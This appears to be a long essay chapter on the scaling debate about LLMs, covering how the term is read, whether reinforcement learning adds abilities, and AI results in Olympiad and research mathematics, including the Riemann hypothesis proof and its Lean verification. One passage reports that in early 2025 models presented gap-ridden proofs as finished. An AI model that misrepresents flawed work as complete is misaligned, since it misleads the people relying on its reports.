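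To use a tool, the model writes a command, such as a short program or a web search, and the harness runs it and adds the result to the text the model is continuing. In the same way, a proof checker can report which step of a proof is wrong. The harness can also carry the model's reasoning from one step to the next, as in GPT-6 Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3. Neither using tools nor carrying reasoning forward changes the network's parameters.

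### Three readings of "scaling LLMs"

- On the pretraining reading, scaling means a larger network and more text, with next-token prediction as the only training.
- On the network reading, it covers any training of the same kind of network, including reinforcement learning, and any amount of computation at answer time.
- On the system reading, it covers everything that engineers attach to the network as well, such as search, code, proof checkers and memory.

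Marcus has used more than one of these. In March 2022 he wrote in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published in Nautilus, that there were "serious holes in the scaling argument". His argument was about pretraining, and it challenged the inference drawn from a 2020 OpenAI paper, which had found that language models predicted text better, in a regular way, as developers added data and computing power. Marcus objected that predicting words is not comprehension, and that the regularity might stop, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had. He also cited early signs that models larger than GPT-3 were gaining little in truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

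But the essay's title is about deep learning, and so is its forecast that deep learning would turn out to be "only a tiny part of what we need to build" for trustworthy AI. Reinforcement learning on a neural network is also deep learning, so the forecast requires at least the network reading.

In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (February 2025), Marcus defined pure scaling as adding more data and processors. He treated computing power used at answer time as something new to scale, and expected it to help for a while on some problems. He still thought it "probably not enough to rescue the rickety enterprise of generative AI", because companies were demonstrating it on mathematics and programming, where they could generate huge amounts of verified training data. Later that year, in The New York Times' *How to Rethink A.I*, he pointed out that Grok 4 had received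 100 times as much training as Grok 2 but was only moderately better. Grok 4 was a reasoning model, so by then he was apparently counting reinforcement learning as scaling.

Some people did defend the pretraining reading of scaling. Marcus quotes Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, who wrote in May 2022, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Sam Altman and LeCun mocked Marcus's 2022 essay.

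Chollet was the clearest about what he meant by scaling. In December 2024 he took the pretraining reading, describing the scaling of 2019 to 2023 as "take the same architecture, train a bigger version on more data", and said it was not enough.

LeCun's claims are broader. Marcus (2022), in *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, collected several of them to argue that LeCun had come to agree with him. LeCun called current deep learning models "necessary but not sufficient" and compared them to a ladder that would never reach the moon. By Marcus's account, he also said reinforcement learning would not be enough for intelligence. With Jacob Browning he wrote, "A system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence". Together these statements amount to the network reading, at least for networks that learn mainly from text. Since LeCun doesn't regard search systems as "pure"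 LLMs, their success isn't evidence against his claims on this reading.

### Was o3 a new architecture?

Chollet took o3's success as proof that "architecture is everything". Unlike earlier GPT models, he thought, it searched through possible chains of reasoning.

People who worked on reasoning models saw less of a break. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* reports that on the day OpenAI announced o3, its researcher Nat McAleese described o1 as "just an LLM trained with RL" and o3 as the result of more reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI suggested that a single language model might be writing all of o3's reasoning, without a separate search. Denny Zhou of Google DeepMind called the combination of search and reinforcement learning a "dead end", but that was an opinion about what works best, not evidence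 about o3.

McAleese was in a position to know, although one post is not a technical description. If he was right, Chollet was right about the behavior but wrong about its cause. A model that tries one idea, rejects it and tries another is searching in the ordinary sense, even if one network writes every word. But it would have learned to do so through further training, and the architecture could have stayed the same. Chollet's claim about scaling would survive this correction if read as a claim about pretraining, but o3 would be a counterexample if the claim was about the network.

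Chollet's guess that o3 depended on experts' examples of reasoning doesn't hold for reasoning models in general. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, without first giving it worked solutions. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, DeepSeek began with some examples.

### Marcus's case for neurosymbolic AI

Marcus's claim of vindication rests on his view that neural networks lack general rules for processing symbols. In the Nautilus essay he divides symbol manipulation into two parts: having symbols that stand for things, and processing them by rules that work whatever the symbols stand for. For example, the rule *x* = *y* + 2 gives 14 when *y* is 12, and it works equally well for a value of *y* that nobody has used before. A lack of such rules would explain why neural networks have trouble outside the training distribution.

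One of Marcus's examples of a hybrid is spelling correction. A search engine can learn from its users' corrections that "teh" means "the". But Google also corrected "cleopxjqco" to "Cleopatra", though probably no user had ever typed that misspelling, and Marcus's colleague Davis attributed this to a mixture of learning and symbolic methods. Marcus also counts DeepMind's AlphaGo as a hybrid, because it combined neural networks with a search through possible Go moves. He adds that much human knowledge already exists in symbolic form, and that engineers can check a symbolic program more easily than a network. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, by Belle and Marcus, makes a scholarly version of the case and argues that large models still have trouble with reliable symbolic reasoning.

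By July 2025 Marcus thought his opponents had accidentally proved him right, a view he stated in the title of *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. When asked why he considered it a failure that AI companies now used harnesses and neurosymbolic tools, he said he didn't. After GPT-6 Astra wrote itself a compact notation for ARC-AGI-3's games, he wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that it was "extraordinarily" vindicating to see an OpenAI product explicitly create and manipulate symbolic models of a world. He said the key question was how robust this ability was, which nobody yet knew, and he expected the model to do best where a machine can check the answers.

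Defenders of scaling can reply that Astra is still a network that produces tokens and is trained by gradient descent, which changes its parameters in many small steps. It learned its notation without anyone designing it, and no one built a symbolic engine into it.

Both sides have a point, because Marcus has made two claims. The first is that intelligent systems need symbols and explicit models of the world. Astra's notes support this, and so does the usefulness of code and proof checkers, which are strictly symbolic systems. His second claim is that neural networks will not develop such models just by training on more data. In 2020 he wrote that waiting for this to happen with ever larger collections of text "is like waiting for a miracle". Astra's notation is evidence against a broad version of the second claim, since a trained network did develop it, but not against the claim about text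 alone, because Astra's training also included reinforcement learning.

By his own distinction, the notes show that Astra has symbols, but not that it processes them by rules that hold for any content. A better test would be to change the names and sizes in a game at random and see whether the same kind of notes still leads to correct moves.

Tools fit his argument better than the notes do. A programming language applies its rules to any value, and engineers had to connect it to the model, so a model with a code interpreter is a hybrid by almost any definition. However, programming languages had existed for decades, and connecting one to an LLM took little time, so this kind of vindication doesn't support a forecast of long timelines.

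### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If reinforcement learning only brings out what pretraining already put into a model, the network reading adds little to the pretraining reading. Researchers have tested this mainly with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem will usually fail on one try but has a better than 99% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries.

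In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one try at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems in 128 tries than its trained version. In one training run, success on a single try rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 tries fell.

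The base models were also quite likely to write the solutions that the trained models produced. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model produce its good solutions more often but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Training a small model on a stronger model's worked solutions did widen the range.

Wen and colleagues objected that allowing a large number of tries rewards luck. They used the AIME, an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues therefore had another LLM check the reasoning, and counted a right answer only if it followed from sound working. On the 2024 and 2025 competitions, the trained model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of tries up to 1,024. It showed no improvement on Minerva,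 which has many problems involving physics, whereas the model's training had covered only mathematics.

Luck cannot explain everything that Yue and colleagues found. They saw the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. They also read the base model's solutions to the AIME problems that were hardest for it, and at least one solution was sound for five of the six problems they could judge.

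Experiments with invented tasks avoid the problem of unknown training data. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught a model to predict what various functions do to a string of characters, one function at a time. They then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the result of another. The model learned to handle new combinations, including longer chains than any it had practiced, but next-token training on the same data did not produce this ability. In a shorter account of the work, Yuan and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning fails to improve pass@k mainly on tasks the base model already does well.

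Other researchers had less success. The models in *OMEGA* (2025) often scored above 69% on two mathematical skills they had practiced separately, but usually failed when a problem needed both. They scored close to zero on problems that needed a new strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended a model's ability to chain steps only if earlier training had included some chained examples.

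The training method explains much of this conflict. If no attempt in a group succeeds, all the weights are zero, so reinforcement learning can only build on something the model already gets right occasionally. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using small networks of 100 million parameters trained from scratch so that they knew exactly what each had practiced. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning improved first-try accuracy but not pass@128. When reinforcement learning used problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the networks could solve only sometimes, pass@128 rose on harder problems too, by up to 42%.

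Qu (2026) draws the same boundary differently in *Primitives and Paths*. Three small models that could carry out every step of a task still learned nothing from reinforcement learning if they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps was enough for them to start learning.

Among publicly released models, the evidence mostly favors Yue and colleagues. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 models with the models they were trained from. Nearly all the gains came from finishing within the length limit and from more reliably solving problems the starting model sometimes got right. Problems the starting model got wrong in all eight tries added at most 2.1 percentage points. But the starting models could already reason at length, so the study measured the effect of further reinforcement learning, not the effect of first turning an ordinary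 LLM into a reasoning model.

Two other results suggest the opposite. After reinforcement learning, the agent in *KARL* (2026) scored higher with two tries than its base model did with sixteen. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on partly pretrained models raised pass@32 as well as pass@1. But sixteen or thirty-two tries are too few to rule out that the base models would catch up with more, as they did for Yue and colleagues.

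How many tries should count is partly a matter of definition. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reserves the term "capability expansion" for problems that the base model could never solve, however many tries it had. That standard is almost impossible to meet, because an LLM that samples from all its tokens has at least a tiny chance of producing any text. Suppose a proof needs 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will produce the whole proof about once in a million tries. If training raises the chance per step to 95%, the model will succeed about 36% of the time. The strict definition wouldn't count this as capability expansion, even though the trained model can usually prove the theorem within a few tries.

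Either answer weakens the argument from failure. If reinforcement learning creates abilities, then further training of the same kind of network supplied what was missing, and premise 4 is false on the network reading. If it only brings out abilities the base models already had, then many of the failures critics cited were failures of elicitation, which undermines premise 2.

Skeptics can still use Yue and colleagues' findings to argue that if the base model sets a ceiling, reinforcement learning will stop helping once a model reaches it, and progress will again depend on pretraining or another new idea. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) suggests where that idea might come from, arguing that new abilities appear when search, tools or interaction change which attempts the model makes. However, the experiments that found a ceiling used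 models of at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how high it is for the leading models.

### What each reading implies for timelines

If scaling means only scaling pretraining, premise 4 has held up fairly well, as the low ARC-AGI-1 scores of LLMs without reasoning training suggest. The test is incomplete because companies had by then put much of their effort into reinforcement learning, and nobody knows what the same effort spent on pretraining would have achieved. But on this reading, premise 5 fails for reasoning training, since OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, two and a half years after Marcus announced that deep learning was hitting a wall.

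On the network reading, premise 4 is false for many of the tasks critics used to defend it, including planning problems with disguised names. It could still be true of abilities that nobody can train with automatically checked answers. Marcus has pointed to this limit since early 2025, and it is a better reason for long timelines than any of the puzzles.

The system reading helps skeptics the least. Marcus has recommended hybrid systems for decades, so he can fairly claim credit when they work, but he cannot then use the limits of a bare LLM to argue that AGI is far away. An argument for long timelines has to use "scaling" in the same sense throughout. If scaling means only pretraining, premise 5 has to cover everything else that developers might add, and one important addition took less than three years. The next could take much longer, since one quick success is weak evidence of how hard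 the remaining problems are.

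## Olympiad and research mathematics as tests of novelty

A mathematics problem can be new in two of the three senses from the first section. An Olympiad problem is a new instance, which a well-trained teenager can solve, while an open problem may need a new method. Neither is a new kind of task, so mathematics is a good test of whether LLMs can go beyond the solutions in their training data, but a poor test of whether they can adapt to unfamiliar kinds of task.

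### Olympiad problems

In March 2025, LLMs could not write Olympiad proofs. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck et al., 2025) tested leading reasoning models on the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of their release, before the solutions could have entered any training data. Human experts graded the full proofs, whereas most earlier tests had checked only final answers. Every model in the first round scored under 5%. The proofs skipped steps and relied on unjustified assumptions, yet the models nearly always presented them as finished. Petrov and colleagues attributed some of these faults to training that mostly rewards correct final answers.

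Marcus and Davis argued the next month that people had greatly exaggerated how well LLMs do mathematics. They were right about the models tested in that first round, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released a few days after the Olympiad, scored about 25% on the same problems.

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Both scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal, which about a tenth of the human contestants reached. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limits. A year earlier, people had to translate the problems into a formal language for DeepMind's systems, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them.

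Neither model solved Problem 6. The task is to lay rectangular tiles of any size on a grid of 2,025 by 2,025 squares so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square, using as few tiles as possible. The minimum is 2,112 tiles. The obvious plan, leaving a diagonal uncovered, takes 4,048. A four-by-four grid shows why that plan does not use the fewest tiles. Each letter below is one tile, and the dots are uncovered squares.

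```
Diagonal, six tiles:     Pinwheel, five tiles:

. A A A                  A . B B
B . C C                  A C C .
B D . E                  . C C D
B D F .                  E E . D
```

To solve Problem 6, a contestant has to give up the natural pattern, find a larger pattern related to the pinwheel, and prove that no other pattern does better. A skeptic could say that the models failed where the familiar idea was wrong. But very few human contestants solved the problem either, so the models may have missed it because it was the hardest.

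Marcus and Davis found the gold-level scores impressive, but asked whether the methods would be useful outside mathematics. The Fields Medalist Terence Tao warned that such scores depend heavily on the conditions, since a team of students would also do much better if they had several days for each problem, or if their leader could hand in only their best attempt. Publicly available models were still far behind. *Proof or Bluff?* tested several on the same Olympiad, and the best scored about 31%, too low for a bronze medal.

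Another gold-level score at the 2026 Olympiad could add little evidence about whether AI could solve novel problems, because two months earlier an OpenAI model had solved a problem that professional mathematicians had failed to solve for 80 years.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of much harder problems. Mathematicians wrote several hundred original problems for it and kept nearly all of them unpublished. A specialist might need hours or days to solve one. Each has a definite answer, such as a large number, that a program can check and that is hard to guess. The leading models at the time solved under 2% of the problems. Tao, who had seen some of the hardest, expected them to "resist AIs for several years at least".

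Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that models had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd, who had been more optimistic than most forecasters, had predicted 32% by the end of that year.

One reason to discount part of the rise in FrontierMath scores is that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to nearly all the problems. Epoch disclosed this only after OpenAI had announced a high score. The benchmark also tests less novelty than its difficulty suggests. Whoever wrote a problem already knew how to solve it, so each is a new instance of a known type of problem, though sometimes a type that only a few specialists would recognize.

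First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, came closer to research. Its ten problems had come up in mathematicians' own work, and each required a complete proof in a specialized field. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least a couple of them had been open for years before the people who set them found solutions. OpenAI posted its model's attempts at all ten, but experts had to judge them because a program could not simply check them against an answer key.

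### Problems that nobody had solved

Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced evenly along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a suitably scaled square grid gives somewhat more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than the grid, meaning that for every fixed *c* above zero, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+*c*) once *n* is large enough. In May 2026, an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating disproved the conjecture. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes one mathematician who credited the model with "ingenious ideas" and another, Jacob Tsimerman, who had once tried to disprove the conjecture and failed. OpenAI followed this with *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, all on problems where no one had improved the main result for at least a decade.

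The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can break down after a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each problem. Under its rules, an example of breakdown also counts if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that such a breakdown can happen. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, write that the announcement set off a heated dispute about how much of the credit belonged to human mathematicians.

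On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts from an internal model. The company had given the model about 4,000 open problems and reported solutions or progress on 372 of them, or 9%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6% of all the problems. Another 27% were solutions of special cases. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Most of the results were general proofs, which have to cover infinitely many cases. Only 78 were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by searching.

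Some manuscripts had mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026) and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal in research mathematics.

One manuscript settles a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm could tell, for every equation built by adding and multiplying whole numbers and unknowns, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. They had hoped to extend that result to fractions using a certain type of formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, but nobody could find one. The model's 62-page proof does not use such a formula, although it depends on two other new results in the same release.

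Later that month, two companies' models overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption in computer science. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with *n* yes-or-no unknowns and a list of conditions such as "A is yes, or B is no, or C is yes". The question is whether any choice of values meets every condition. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods exist, but the hypothesis was that the time for any method must still grow at least as fast as 2^(*cn*), for some fixed *c* above zero.

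OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on October 26, and Anthropic posted its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). The exponent in the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than *n*. According to Anthropic, an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Many published papers had assumed the hypothesis was true, so a system that only repeated what experts believed would have been unlikely to refute it.

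On November 23, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 20-by-20 table, each formula has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ terms, but a shortcut that students learn gives the determinant in a few thousand steps. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. No formula-like procedure can compute it with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of the table's size. In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), Fortnow called this the most important result of the year in computational complexity, at least "for now".

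### The Riemann hypothesis

The best-known result, an apparent proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, came three days earlier. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains the hypothesis as a claim about how regularly the prime numbers occur. Suppose each whole number *x* above 1 had a 1/ln *x* chance of being prime. The number of primes up to *n* would then be close to the sum of these chances, with an error of roughly √*n* at most. If the hypothesis is true, the actual number of primes is always about that close to the sum. Up to a million, for example, the sum is about 78,630 and there are 78,498 primes, a difference of about 130, while √*n* is 1,000.

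Bernhard Riemann put this in terms of the zeta function in 1859. The function's zeros are the inputs at which it equals zero, and his form of the hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros have a real part of exactly ½. AI models came closer to a proof in stages. Earlier in 2026, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt one, and Claude failed but found a smaller new result. The paper lists Claude as its author and credits the employee with posing the problem and guiding the work. One of OpenAI's October manuscripts then proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, said nobody had imagined that anyone would prove such a strong partial result without also proving the full hypothesis.

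Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the full proof on November 20. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's account of who did what. Mathematicians had already proved a similar hypothesis in a simpler setting, using a method due to Sergei Stepanov. That method makes a function vanish several times over at the same points, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers because they cannot be differentiated. Alpöge had found a toy problem that combined two quite different ideas, and he steered the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then proposed imitating the repeated vanishing with a chain of theta lifts, a known way to turn one highly symmetric function into another. For a sum of length *X*, it suggested a chain of length √*X*. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish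 mathematicians, and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Almost nobody had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, notes that the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus had been 2035 days before, and that Tao had suggested 2050 a month before that. In September 2024, Marcus had accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the problem.

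One doubt about the other results is that a company that tries 4,000 problems will solve whichever ones suit its model, and people may then overestimate how hard those were. The Riemann hypothesis is a fairer test than a problem that became famous for being solved. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, pointed out that people had been naming it for decades as the problem whose solution by AI would be a warning sign.

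### How mathematicians checked the proofs

Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines long, and nobody has read it through. He wrote it with Claude in Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a computer can check every step. Lean's users maintain Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems.

Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day after four checks:

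1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same result.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The first and third checks are necessary because a computer can confirm only that a proof establishes the statement in the code, and that statement might differ from the one mathematicians care about. The fourth guards against bugs in Lean itself, which Aaronson mentions have in the past allowed proofs that 0 = 1. Two of the checkers come with proofs that, assuming standard set theory, they cannot accept an invalid proof.

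Aaronson also observed that, as of November 20, no AI result with a Lean certificate had been retracted, although several without one had failed. Of the October results, 42% came with complete certificates. Mathematicians have also started using Lean to establish priority. During the Navier–Stokes dispute, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) described Lean proofs as a time-stamp, a way to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form people can follow.

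### Marcus's objections

Marcus responded to the October release within a day. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), he complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the model's architecture, training, procedure or failure rate. He wrote that the system might be a real step toward AGI or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data "with no generality whatsoever", and that outsiders could not tell which.

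He was wrong about the failure rate, because OpenAI had published how many problems it had tried, but right about the architecture and training. OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the proofs, too little for outsiders to reconstruct how the model found the rest.

Marcus made a fuller argument about the Riemann hypothesis in November, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026). He called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but thought people had misinterpreted it. He credited Alpöge with guiding the whole process and doubted that current AI could have done it alone. He argued that if AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed the mathematician.

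Alpöge's account supports Marcus on the first point. Alpöge chose the toy problem and the direction, and a less gifted user might have made no progress. However, Marcus's description doesn't fit the other results. OpenAI told Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent, and Anthropic's model found its 3-SAT algorithm without help. Human guidance may explain why the Riemann proof came as early as November, but it cannot explain how models solved hundreds of other open problems.

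People still chose the problems, so these results don't test LeCun's claim that LLMs are poor at asking questions. A famous open problem is also already known to be valuable to solve, and it often has a history of failed approaches.

Marcus's second objection was that the proof depended on Lean and Mathlib. He estimated that hundreds if not thousands of people had built Mathlib's more than two million lines over several years, and said that no other field has anything like it. Alpöge's code does build directly on Mathlib, but Mathlib holds established mathematics, and Lean mostly tests steps that somebody else proposes. They helped in the way a library and a careful referee would help a human mathematician, and neither supplied the long chain of theta lifts.

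It is less clear how much the October results owed to Lean. OpenAI said it would add more Lean versions as it obtained them, which suggests that the model found many of its proofs before they were formalized. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained the model, so it may still have used Lean in training. Marcus's point is strongest here, since even a model that can do without a proof checker on a given problem may have become good at proofs only because mathematics offers so many problems whose answers a machine can check.

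### Whether the proofs contain new ideas

Marcus also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the Riemann proof had introduced no new techniques or concepts, and he called the 250,000-page proof "hardly elegant". He wrote this two days after the announcement, before anyone had had time to study it.

The early evidence mostly points the other way. The Lean and Mathlib communities looked forward to work that would explain "the new ideas in this proof". *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science* (Neuroskeptic, 2026) reports that experts consider the proof brilliantly creative, and that it draws on a huge range of mathematics in unexpected ways. Its length has also turned out to be partly an accident of the first version. Alpöge had predicted that others would simplify the proof, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed by computer a version of only 76,000 lines, less than half a percent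 of the original (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

Other results look less original. Leech and colleagues quote a judgment that the October paper on the zeta function contained "nothing much" in the way of new ideas. By its own description, the paper mainly made two existing methods work together, although it also introduced a new sieve (a tool for filtering numbers).

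Whether these proofs contain new ideas depends on what counts as new. If a new combination of known methods counts, several of them qualify, along with most good work by human mathematicians. If a new idea has to be a concept that opens a new field, as Galois's work on equations did, there is no clear example yet, though one would be hard to recognize within weeks. Galois died in 1832, his main papers were not published until 1846, and other mathematicians took decades to develop them. Aaronson expects that people will need years to work out the ideas in the Riemann proof for themselves.

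A skeptic who now says that models only recombine what they know therefore needs to give an example of a human proof that does more. If hardly any proofs do, then almost all mathematicians also lack the ability that models are said to lack, and premise 3, that general intelligence needs this ability, becomes implausible.

### Deep Blue or Move 37

Marcus compared the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which he called an amazing use of brute force that "didn't generalize to all that much else". Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, instead compared the proof to Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Commentators at first took the move for a mistake, but it became famous as an example of a machine finding something people had missed.

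Deep Blue is the better comparison in one respect. Anthropic hasn't published the full record of how Claude arrived at the proof, so readers see only the approach that worked. Neuroskeptic suspects that Claude tried and discarded a vast number of others. If so, its search may have somewhat resembled that of Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million chess positions a second.

The comparison fails in other respects. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Alpöge used a general-purpose LLM. OpenAI's October results covered most broad areas of mathematics. Leech and colleagues put the cost of an average result very roughly at $100 to $1,000, which buys far too little computing power for a blind search through possible proofs. Chess also has a fixed board and a short list of legal moves, while a mathematician can introduce any definition that seems useful.

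Chess and Go don't settle whether skill at mathematics will transfer, which is the question behind Marcus's comparison. Neither Deep Blue nor AlphaGo was useful outside its own game. The kind of model now used for mathematics can do many other things, so researchers can test for transfer directly instead of relying on a precedent.

### Proofs that nobody understands

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof must do more than guarantee that a statement is true. People must also be able to understand it and share its ideas, so that anyone with the right training can check it without trusting somebody else. A formal proof that only a machine can follow may be correct, but it doesn't meet this second requirement, so they consider the Riemann proof an empty triumph and arguably no proof at all. Their objection has little to do with how AI found the proofs.

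Many mathematicians share part of this concern. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in the Lean community, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Tao had argued in a lecture that summer that mathematicians should care less about being first to prove a result and more about what he called proof digestion, which includes explaining a proof, refereeing it and eventually giving a theorem "its right proof rather than its first proof". A month before the Riemann announcement, he also said that mathematics was leaving its heroic age for an industrial one, in which exciting things would become possible and some things would be lost.

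De Toffoli and Duede are persuasive about what mathematicians want. Knowing for certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true changed little, since nearly everyone already believed it, and much of a proof's value would have come from what it taught people.

Their argument is much weaker as a reply about what AI can do. Whether a system can find a proof doesn't depend on whether people have understood the proof yet. If a human mathematician had written the same 17 million lines, her colleagues would be frustrated, but nobody would conclude that she was bad at proving theorems. The objection also applies to only some of the results. The October manuscripts are papers in ordinary mathematical prose, and computer scientists understood the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis well enough to simplify it within days.

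### Which claims about novelty are false

The claim that LLMs can solve only problems whose solutions resemble ones in their training data is false, at least for systems that combine an LLM with reinforcement learning, tools and a lot of computing power. The claim was plausible in March 2025, when every model but one scored under 5% on fresh Olympiad problems. It was disproved when a model first solved an open problem on its own.

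Marcus could answer that proving theorems is still inside the training distribution, since models have trained on so many proofs. He would be right that proof is a familiar kind of task. But if the distribution is wide enough to include the Riemann hypothesis, a model confined to it can still do research at the highest level, and being unable to leave it is a much smaller handicap than critics supposed.

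Premise 1 no longer holds for mathematics, even on problems that nearly every mathematician fails to solve. These systems have found new methods, so anyone who defended premise 3 by saying that general intelligence requires this ability now has to name a different one. The results don't refute the claim that models have trouble with new kinds of tasks. They also don't show that the models are reliable, since OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about nine in ten of the problems it tried.

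Results in mathematics also leave open how well models can do research where nobody can check the answer quickly. Suppose a system solves a hard problem once in a thousand attempts. With a proof checker, it can make 10,000 attempts, discard the failures, and almost certainly end up with a correct proof. Without one, about ten of the 10,000 answers would be right, but the system would have no way to tell which.

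Some evidence suggests that the ability doesn't depend entirely on having a checker available when the model is used. More than half of the October results came without complete Lean certificates, and OpenAI withdrew only three manuscripts in the first days. So unless the model used Lean in ways the company hasn't described, it must have had a fairly good sense of which arguments were sound. But the results were still in mathematics, where the model could have learned that sense from problems with checkable answers.

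Neuroskeptic, who works in neuroscience, expects the effect to differ between sciences. Physics may benefit quickly, because getting the mathematics right is a large part of the work. In biology and the social sciences, a lack of proofs almost never holds research back. A biologist has to collect data, which takes time and always leaves some doubt, so a wrong hypothesis can last for years before an experiment refutes it.

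## Failures that persist in late 2026

By late 2026, the leading models could solve most of the trick questions, disguised puzzles and unfamiliar games that critics had cited against them. They still sometimes miscounted the objects in a picture, and they produced office work that an employer would send back. They also carried little of what they learned on one job over to the next, beyond what somebody had written down. These failures support different premises of the argument for long timelines, and some were shrinking faster than others.

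### Best performance and reliability

Gwern judged GPT-3 by what it could do at least once with a good prompt, while Marcus and Davis judged it by whether it was right every time. When a model is proving a theorem, one correct proof is enough, but a model that pays invoices needs to be reliable.

Suppose a model answers one type of question correctly 97% of the time. If its errors are independent, the chance that it gets ten out of ten variants right is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. For a hundred variants, the chance is under 5%.

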